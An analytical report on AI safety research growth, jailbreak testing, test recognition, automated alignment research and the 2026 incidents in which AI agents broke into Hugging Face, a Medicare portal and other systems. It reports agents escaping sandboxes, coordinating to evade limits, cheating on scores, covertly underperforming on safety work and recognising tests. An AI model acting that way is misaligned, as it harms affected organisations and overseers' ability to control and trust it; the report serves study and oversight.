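Every safety framework depends on research, because a company that promises to make a model safe before releasing it needs a safeguard that works and a test that would reveal if it didn't. Some of this research deals with misuse, such as a model helping someone build a weapon. Alignment research, which deals with the model's own conduct, aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do.

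Alignment and safety research can gain people, money and computing power, and produce more papers and software tools, without making AI systems measurably safer. Researchers may study problems that matter little for the strongest models, or they may show that a safeguard fails but not find a better one. Companies may not adopt the methods that work. Safety problems also change with each new model, so a method that made a chatbot reliable in 2023 may do little for an agent that works unsupervised for a day.

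### People, papers and money

Few people work on AI safety full time. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, a rise of 40% a year. The count covers organisations that focus on the safety of very advanced AI or contribute significantly to it, and it includes governance and advocacy as well as technical work. It is probably too low, since one reader objected that dozens of organisations were missing and the author agreed to add some. If a similar share was missing in both years, the growth rate is still about right.

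The number of papers has grown much faster. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to pick out AI safety papers from the titles and abstracts of all papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
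| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew 15.5-fold from 2022 to 2025, doubling about every nine months, while the total number of papers grew 2.5-fold. Some of the growth in safety papers may be relabelling, since researchers have more reason to mention safety in an abstract now that the subject is popular. The count excludes papers mainly about fairness, truthfulness or general reliability. It also misses preprints, blog posts and company reports, where much safety research appears.

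A broader count shows slower growth. The field has no standard definition of safety research, so the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, wrote its own, which *How we define AI safety tools* explains. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. It finds that safety research grew 312% over that period, or about a third a year, but still made up only about 2% of all AI research. These figures cover articles with English titles and abstracts, so they omit work published only in Chinese and companies' private research.

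ETO's *AI safety* has newer data, for 2019 to 2024, in which American output grew 66% and Chinese output 365%. These figures differ from the conference figures partly because the conferences' steepest rise came in 2024. Still, rapid growth at three conferences doesn't mean safety research grew as fast everywhere.

The papers also cover some subjects much more than others. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the conferences since 2019, 657 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 457 are about training models to be aligned. Only 53 are about monitoring, 34 about scheming and deception, and nine about control, which means preventing harm even from a misaligned model. These last three subjects make up 4% of the total, although they matter most for agents that act with little supervision. Companies may do more of this work privately.

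Acknowledgements in the papers show who funds some of the research, but not how much they spend. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, is acknowledged in 120 papers, and the next most common philanthropic funder in ten. Most of the new papers come from outside the dedicated safety field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. This helps explain how the number of papers grew 15-fold while the dedicated staff less than tripled.

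OpenAI reports that its researchers' documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company. Part of the rise came from new staff and the rest from existing researchers who moved to safety work. Growth sped up after OpenAI responded to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

At one doubling every four months, the task horizon would have quadrupled over the same eight months. Hours of work and task lengths are different quantities, so this doesn't show that safety fell behind. But additional staff also need computing power to test their ideas. If Cotra's square-root model of research also holds for safety, 77% more labour with no extra experiment compute would speed up progress by only 33%.

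### Stronger but uneven safeguards

The clearest improvement is in safeguards against misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures their strength by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that this time rose 40-fold for biological misuse between two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. It went from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

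A 40-fold rise in six months is more than five doublings, far more than the task horizon grew in any six months. But a comparison of two models doesn't establish a trend, and AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The protection was also narrow. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The researcher attributed the improvement to developers' effort and investment, not to more capable models. Safeguards therefore won't automatically keep pace with model capabilities.

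AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found a universal jailbreak for its cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version. The earlier biological safeguards lasted about as long. Two figures from different subjects can't show a trend, but they give no sign that the best safeguards became much harder to defeat. GPT-5.5 was also much more capable than the models of 2025, so a successful attacker would gain more.

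FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, compared four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026. It tested each model with 1,500 attacks based on publicly documented techniques. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, such as biology or cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the results.

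| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | more than $14,200 |

The last two rows don't prove that those models are secure, because FAR.AI used a basic set of known attacks, whereas AISI's experts can invent new ones. The US government had suspended Fable 5 in June over a reported but disputed jailbreak.

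The differences between companies support the AISI researcher's explanation. Two developers had safeguards that withstood the known attacks, so the other two could probably have done much better with existing methods. The weaker safeguards limit how much the best ones protect the public, because an attacker who needs something that any of the four models can provide will use the one that costs $58 to jailbreak.

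Progress can also reverse. When OpenAI prepared GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for release in November 2026, it found that they resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. OpenAI disclosed this in its safety documentation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the documentation in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the adjustment only partly solved the problem.

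### When models recognise a test

Testers can see whether an attack on a safeguard worked, but tests of a model's behaviour are less conclusive because the model may detect that it is being tested and act differently.

OpenAI tried to reduce scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. With Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, it measured how often models deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to a task. It then trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025).

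OpenAI warned that rare but serious failures remained, and that the models might have got better at recognising tests. A hypothetical case shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but only 1% of tests that it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is

$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.8\%.$$

If a later model recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to 1.45%, which makes the model look almost twice as safe even though it behaves no better in real use.

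Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, said it was being tested, or refused to continue for that reason, about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* points out that counting such remarks misses cases where a model recognises the test but doesn't say so.

Anthropic used interpretability to look for these silent cases. Researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that corresponded to ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". The patterns grew stronger during training and appeared when the model read invented emails meant to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed the patterns and repeated some of the tests, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

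Even then, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, and Anthropic concluded that test recognition explained only part of the improvement. This result was useful because it let Anthropic estimate how far to trust its own test scores. Anthropic could not work out how the model would behave in every real situation, and it did not rule out that test recognition had lowered the measured rate of deception.

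Later models continued to show signs of recognising alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests but showed more of these signs. Mowshowitz thinks such scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. He may be right, because if the newer model recognised more tests and behaved better in those, its conduct elsewhere may have become worse. But if recognition had little effect, its conduct may not have changed, and the scores don't show which is the case.

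Developers can also look for signs of deception or sabotage in a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem. OpenAI's results on scheming depended partly on this text being readable and trustworthy. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*.

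Tests can miss problems even if a model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. When OpenAI gave some staff access to a model trained to work on long tasks, it saw failures that its tests before deployment had not covered. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training and began to monitor whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents the experience as support for deploying models in stages. Staged deployment gives researchers evidence that they can't easily get in advance, but it also means that some safety research starts only after a failure.

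### Automated alignment research

AI has already made capability research faster, so it might speed up safety research too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this at Anthropic with agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), power seeking and making claims that a source doesn't support.

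For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method and wrote the code. A separate monitor checked the code for shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again.

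The score combined three to five tests of the same failure. If a model scored $s_0$ on a test before training and $s$ afterwards, with 1 as a perfect score, the training closed

$$\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. With two tests, closing half the gap on both gives 0.5, but closing 90% on one and 10% on the other gives only 0.3. They also disqualified any method that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

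The agents reduced all ten failures. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents trained against only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so the results depended heavily on the people who had chosen the tests.

#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, up to eight hours each to propose methods. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so running five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the chips used for training. A human researcher received $150 an hour.

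The comparison favoured the agents because the human researchers couldn't see their results and revise their ideas. The agents also had about 150 scored attempts, and only the best counted. If 150 methods were equally good and random error in the scores had a standard deviation of two points, the highest-scoring one would look about five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

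In 30 runs of each kind, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This suggests that experienced researchers add little at this stage when the problem already has good tests. The runs didn't test how much they add when nobody yet knows what to measure.

#### Larger models and cheating

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Future safety work may similarly depend on current models helping to align stronger ones. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full alignment training. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples.

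The agent was optimising for the same ten failures that the audit measured, but a company has to worry about many others. The early version had also received some alignment training. The result shows that a model can do part of the work on a slightly stronger model, but not that it could replace the whole process.

Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and excluded those attempts from their results. Most involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None became a reported method. But Opus 4.8 also did the final review of suspected cheating, so it may have missed tricks that another version of itself would accept as legitimate. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that pursued high scores more aggressively could manipulate the tests.

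#### Problems without a reliable score

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the hardest alignment problems differ from the ten in Anthropic's study. If a company uses one AI system to help align its successor, the first system might sabotage the research, or nobody might find a solution, in which case people would at least know they had failed. The paper focuses on another danger, that the research looks convincing but contains errors that neither the people nor the AI notices, and the company wrongly concludes that the successor is safe.

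Some researchers argue that alignment research includes important tasks with no clear standard of success, many of which are hard for people to supervise. For example, researchers may have to judge whether a model that behaves well in tests will still do so once it has far more power, and they can't safely give it that power to find out. If AI systems produce more of this research than people can check, and the systems share the same blind spots, adding more systems won't reveal the errors.

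Chen and colleagues largely accept this limit and chose failures with public tests partly because of it. They also expect some failures to appear only when an agent works for days. In their study, a team of five agents typically scored about 150 methods in two days, but it would have had no results by then if each experiment had taken three days. Capability research also involves long experiments, but Chen and colleagues think its feedback is easier to obtain, so safety could keep improving and still fall further behind.

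Some simple arithmetic shows how checking can limit the gain. Suppose AI makes all other research work ten times as fast but doesn't help people check results. If checking originally takes a fraction $q$ of a project's time, the whole project becomes

$$\frac{1}{q+(1-q)/10}$$

times as fast. A capability project with 10% checking would speed up 5.3 times, while a safety project with 50% checking would speed up only 1.8 times. These percentages are invented, and better tests could reduce the difference. Chen and colleagues propose, for instance, turning a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test that agents can work on. Researchers would still have to discover the failure and make sure the test measured it.

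GPT-6 Astra may also be less helpful on safety research than on other work. In an OpenAI coding test, it met about 10% of the hidden criteria when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when a matched task was framed as capability research, according to *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (thezvi).

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doesn't expect safety to keep up with capabilities automatically. On 6 September 2026, the company reported that its researchers got 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked themselves. That day, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). He called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make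 safety rules mandatory (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

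## The agent incidents of 2026 and how fast institutions reacted

Pachocki had reason for concern because, eight weeks earlier, OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. This was one of several cases in 2026 in which AI agents entered other people's computer systems without permission during training or testing. Companies and governments had to react within days, mostly without rules written for such incidents.

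| Case | Event | Detection | Public disclosure | First corrective step | New binding rule by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Pause in some tests, by 31 August | No US federal law |
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | Late September | Repairs to the portal, from 14 September | None; bill planned for 2027 |
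| Hugging Face | 10 to 13 July | By 16 July at Hugging Face; 19 July at OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | End of OpenAI's test runs, from 19 July | No US federal law |
| OpenAI research model on the internet | September | By 20 September | 25 or 26 September | Training pause, from 20 September | No US federal law |

### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. Many got stuck and went looking for the answers elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

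The first sign came on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents on an internal OpenAI server. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour late that month, but the leaders who handled the next stage didn't know how significant the behaviour was. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The security team opened an incident the next day, and by 8 July OpenAI had rebuilt the server. The company then restarted the tests, and agents reached the internet again the same day.

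OpenAI reacted to the crash within a day, but it fixed the server without realising that its agents were working together to get around their limits. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. The governance gap seems worse, since somebody at OpenAI had seen the behaviour six weeks before the break-in.

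The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI received its first useful alert on 19 July, about unusual activity on its own network, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

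OpenAI acted quickly once the right people knew. It told the public on 21 July, two days after the alert but 70 days after the first note on the server.

### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. When one public body refused to give it some data, the agent entered a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurer Medicare, and copied non-public statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

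Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails that the government tabled in parliament. It dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date as 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), probably because it was still the 18th in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August, after searching records of billions of past agent runs. (Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) puts the discovery on 11 August, another difference that time zones could explain.)

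OpenAI told Services Australia about the flaw on 10 September by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff first looked at the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI safety institute didn't hear about the flaw until nine days after the email.

The agency therefore heard about the breach 83 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to tell the agency. The EU's Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and a similar rule in Australia would have saved 24 days. Most of the delay came before the discovery, so better monitoring would have helped more than a reporting deadline.

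The government's handling was slow too. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that attackers used to need about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now need about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If that is even roughly right, checking an inbox once a day is no longer adequate. The government also missed a chance to hear the news in person when the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman early in September, a week before OpenAI's formal notice and about three weeks after OpenAI had documented the breach.

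### Anthropic's breaches and the British test

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered real computer systems without authorisation in three incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for testing, and that an outside company's test environment was misconfigured, so the models could reach the internet. The incidents dated back to April, so at least one was not made public for about three months or longer.

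Anthropic had already begun moving many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy in early April, around the time it announced Claude Mythos Preview, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. But the engineers were strengthening Anthropic's own defences, and the weak point turned out to be an outside tester's setup.

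The models' conduct was a second problem. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model gives up or goes out of bounds. OpenAI also traced much of its own trouble to agents rarely giving up on tasks that seemed impossible. Before these cases, a tester could treat an unsolvable question as a harmless flaw in a test, but a persistent agent may go out of bounds trying to solve it.

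The UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own on 4 August. Its researchers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, again without cyber safeguards, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The institute found no resulting harm and said the model had not escaped its test environment, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The case is still uncomfortable for governments that want to do more of this testing themselves, because removing a model's safeguards makes the test more dangerous.

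### How long the pauses lasted

Both companies stopped some of their work.

| Company | Work that stopped | Duration | Conditions for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Repairs after simulated escapes; no internet access in training |
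| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Until about the end of August | New rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still closed on 31 August | Manual review or better monitoring |

OpenAI's first pause covered more than the two-week halt. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, explains that right after the break-in the company also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed them one by one. Some restarted fairly soon, but many runs involving GPT-6 Astra were still paused in mid-August, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold until smaller runs provided more evidence that the model behaved well.

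The most important change was in monitoring, which before July had not covered every training and test run that involved tools. Under the new system, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the run. In July, eight days passed between the break-in and OpenAI's first useful alert. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the model activity it watches, enough that a competitor might be tempted to do without it.

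The new controls did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training again. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, so the pause began on 20 September. It seems more likely that NDTV's "2" is a slip for "20" than that OpenAI waited 18 days to pause.

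*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) suggests a different cause for the pause, which OpenAI announced hours after disclosing that its agents had overstepped their instructions on federal websites during the summer. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The two accounts are compatible if the escape caused the pause and the disclosure happened to come on the same day.

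OpenAI promised to restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It tested the safeguards by having teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents succeeded through flaws that OpenAI had not known about, which it fixed before restarting. ANI quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This leaves open whether a more capable agent could find a harder way.

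Outsiders couldn't confirm that the problem was solved either. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had resumed training three weeks before the report, after deciding for itself that it had met the conditions it had set.

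Anthropic did much the same. Accounts of its restart conflict slightly. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company was lifting its pause on outside cyber tests, but Gizmodo found no date for this in the same announcement. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August.

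### What governments did

Australia reacted most directly. In September its government ordered a rapid review, run within the public service, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations, two months after OpenAI's email. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Albanese promised a regulator that could test models and impose large penalties, and that he said the law "needs to get ahead of" a fast-changing world.

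The recommendations were more tentative than the announcement. On reporting, the recommendation was only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) points out. The government did not publish the findings behind the recommendations. The schedule has also slipped. In September a minister wanted to introduce bills before the end of the year and pass them in early 2027, but by November the plan was to introduce them in 2027.

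OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty in Australia for the Medicare breach. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted that the company's response had not been good enough. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, since reporting was voluntary. Their support is plausible, because a company that reports voluntarily suffers embarrassment that a quieter competitor avoids.

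The hearing also produced some evidence of improvement. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to warn New South Wales within 48 hours about another case of unauthorised access. If so, OpenAI cut the time it took to notify a victim from 29 days to two. No law required it to do so, though the prospect of one may have influenced the company.

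The EU was the only one of these governments that already had a law in force for frontier models. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic but had not announced any resulting proceedings by December.

The incidents changed the debate in Washington more than they changed the rules. Condon reports that by late September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown. President Trump replied that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". In an AP-NORC poll that month, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. According to AP, by early December Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and the group Irreplaceable had started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development so that Congress would have time to write good laws.

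The executives' own calls had led to some voluntary steps, mainly the promise of embedded evaluators and Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model. These two steps required no change in the law, and neither company had stopped frontier development for more than a few weeks.

### Whether the companies learned

New cases kept coming to light through September, but the Medicare breach had happened three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and the first of Anthropic's incidents was earlier still. The order of disclosure therefore doesn't show that nobody had learned anything from July. The number of disclosed incidents can also rise because companies are looking harder. The public heard about these earlier cases later partly because OpenAI had begun to search its old records, which led it to warn more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

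The September escape is the better test because it came after OpenAI had tightened its controls. Prevention failed again, but the reaction was much better, assuming the escape happened on 20 September. In that case, OpenAI paused the same day and told the public within a week. In the spring, it took almost two months to connect the agents' behaviour to a serious risk, and did so only after they had attacked another company.

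This is real learning, but each step followed a failure. OpenAI had two chances to act before anyone else was affected, in late May and on 5 July, and missed both. Its agents had shown what they could do, and OpenAI needed no new science to pause the tests until somebody understood why the agents were online. It lacked a rule that such behaviour automatically stops the work, though its 30-minute limit is now close to one.

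The companies were unusually open about their agents' break-ins to other people's computers. OpenAI presented the Hugging Face case at a security conference two weeks after admitting its role, then published a 37-page technical report. It also asked METR and Redwood to investigate, and they published 91 pages on the same day as OpenAI's report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI limited that investigation to 7 to 13 July, so METR and Redwood did not examine the warnings of May and June, or the six days after 13 July when the agents were still active and OpenAI had not noticed. Those periods matter most for judging the company.

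How much was disclosed also depended on the audience. In August the public got a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in, while Services Australia, itself a victim, was still waiting for an email about a breach that OpenAI had already documented. All of this concerns companies that looked for incidents. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of records after the Hugging Face break-in and found no similar cases on Australian sites. The search gives that finding some weight. If a developer has reported no incidents and published no such search, its agents may be safer, or it may not know what they have done.

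## Comparing the dates of responses with the growth of capability

OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face break-in two days after its first useful alert. The EU took 32 months after ChatGPT's launch to apply duties to developers of models like the ones behind it. METR's task horizons give a rough idea of how far AI advanced during such delays.

### Eight responses on one timeline

The table counts days from 30 November 2022. The last column gives the growth in the 50% task horizon up to the date of application, or up to adoption if the response has no clear date of application. It assumes one doubling every 131 days, METR's figure for models since 2023.

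| Response | Adopted | Applied | First enforcement or use | Growth in task horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules for generative AI | before day 258 | 258 | – | 4-fold |
| Anthropic's safety framework | about 290 | about 290 | 904 | 5-fold |
| Biden's order on AI | 334 | – | revoked on day 782 | 6-fold |
| UK safety institute | about 337 | – | no powers | 6-fold |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 610 | 976 | about 1,365 | 175-fold |
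| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 610 | 1,828 (planned) | – | 16,000-fold, if the rate holds |
| California's SB 53 | 1,034 | 1,128 | – | 390-fold |
| US suspension of Anthropic's models | 1,290 | 1,290 | 1,290 | 920-fold |

A dash means the stage hasn't happened or has no clear public date. For the EU, adoption is the day the Act entered into force, and first enforcement is the AI Office's first formal request for information. For Anthropic, first use is the release of the first model with the stricter safeguards.

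The four fastest responses came from executives or regulators who didn't need a legislature's vote. All four were in place within a year, while the task horizon grew four- to sixfold. Legislation took effect much later, after the task horizon had grown at least 175-fold. The suspension of Anthropic's models took effect within hours and looks slow only because the count starts at ChatGPT's release.

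### The EU's 976 days

The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, 976 days after ChatGPT's launch. The original doubling time comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, who put it at 207 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the 131 days used in the table. The two rates produce very different results:

$$\frac{976}{207} = 4.7 \text{ doublings}, \qquad \frac{976}{131} = 7.5 \text{ doublings}.$$

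The task horizon grew about 26-fold at the slower rate and 175-fold at the faster one. As a check, the measured horizon rose 61-fold between two models released near the ends of the period, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5.

| Basis | Period | Doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207-day rate, models from 2019 to early 2025 | 976 days | 4.7 | 26-fold |
| 131-day rate, models since 2023 | 976 days | 7.5 | 175-fold |
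| GPT-4 to GPT-5, enlarged task suite | 877 days | 5.9 | 61-fold |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5, original task suite | 877 days | 4.7 | 26-fold |

Much of the spread comes from the years each rate covers. The 207-day rate includes the slower progress between 2019 and 2022, mostly before the period counted here. METR's 89-day rate would give 11 doublings, but it leaves out the slower first year after ChatGPT's release.

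The measured 61-fold rise covers a slightly shorter period because GPT-4 came out more than three months after ChatGPT. At the same pace of one doubling every 148 days, the horizon would double 6.6 times over the full 976 days, growing about 97-fold. The 131-day rate gives a higher figure, probably because GPT-4 was unusually strong for its date. A version released eight months later had almost the same horizon, 3.6 minutes. A line fitted to all the models therefore starts lower than GPT-4 and rises more steeply than a line from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

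The choice of tasks matters just as much. When METR enlarged its suite, GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the measured growth between the two models went from 26-fold to 61-fold. METR estimates that task selection often makes a model's horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain, because as of January 2026 METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

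The growth in time horizon from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is less uncertain than the two models' separate statistical intervals suggest. GPT-4's interval runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes and GPT-5's from 117 to 480, so combining the extremes would allow growth of anywhere from 17-fold to 300-fold. But Kwa and colleagues point out that errors are highly correlated between models. A suite with too many easy tasks raises every model's horizon, and much of the error cancels out when one horizon is divided by another.

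For this period, the 131-day rate and the measured pair are better guides than the 207-day rate. They imply 6.5 to 7.5 doublings before the EU's duties applied. *WeirdML Time Horizons* separately calculates horizons for a machine-learning benchmark, using a language model's estimates of how long the work would take people. Its doubling time of 4.8 months gives a similar result, 6.7 doublings in 976 days.

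### Other starting events, stages and measures

The choice of starting event can change the result even more than the choice of rate. On 6 November 2026, the AI Office sent OpenAI detailed questions about its agents' break-ins. This was 1,437 days, or 11 doublings, after ChatGPT's launch, but 108 days, or less than one doubling, after OpenAI publicly admitted the Hugging Face attack. The longer figure includes the time the EU needed to create its legal powers, while the shorter one measures how quickly it used its existing powers.

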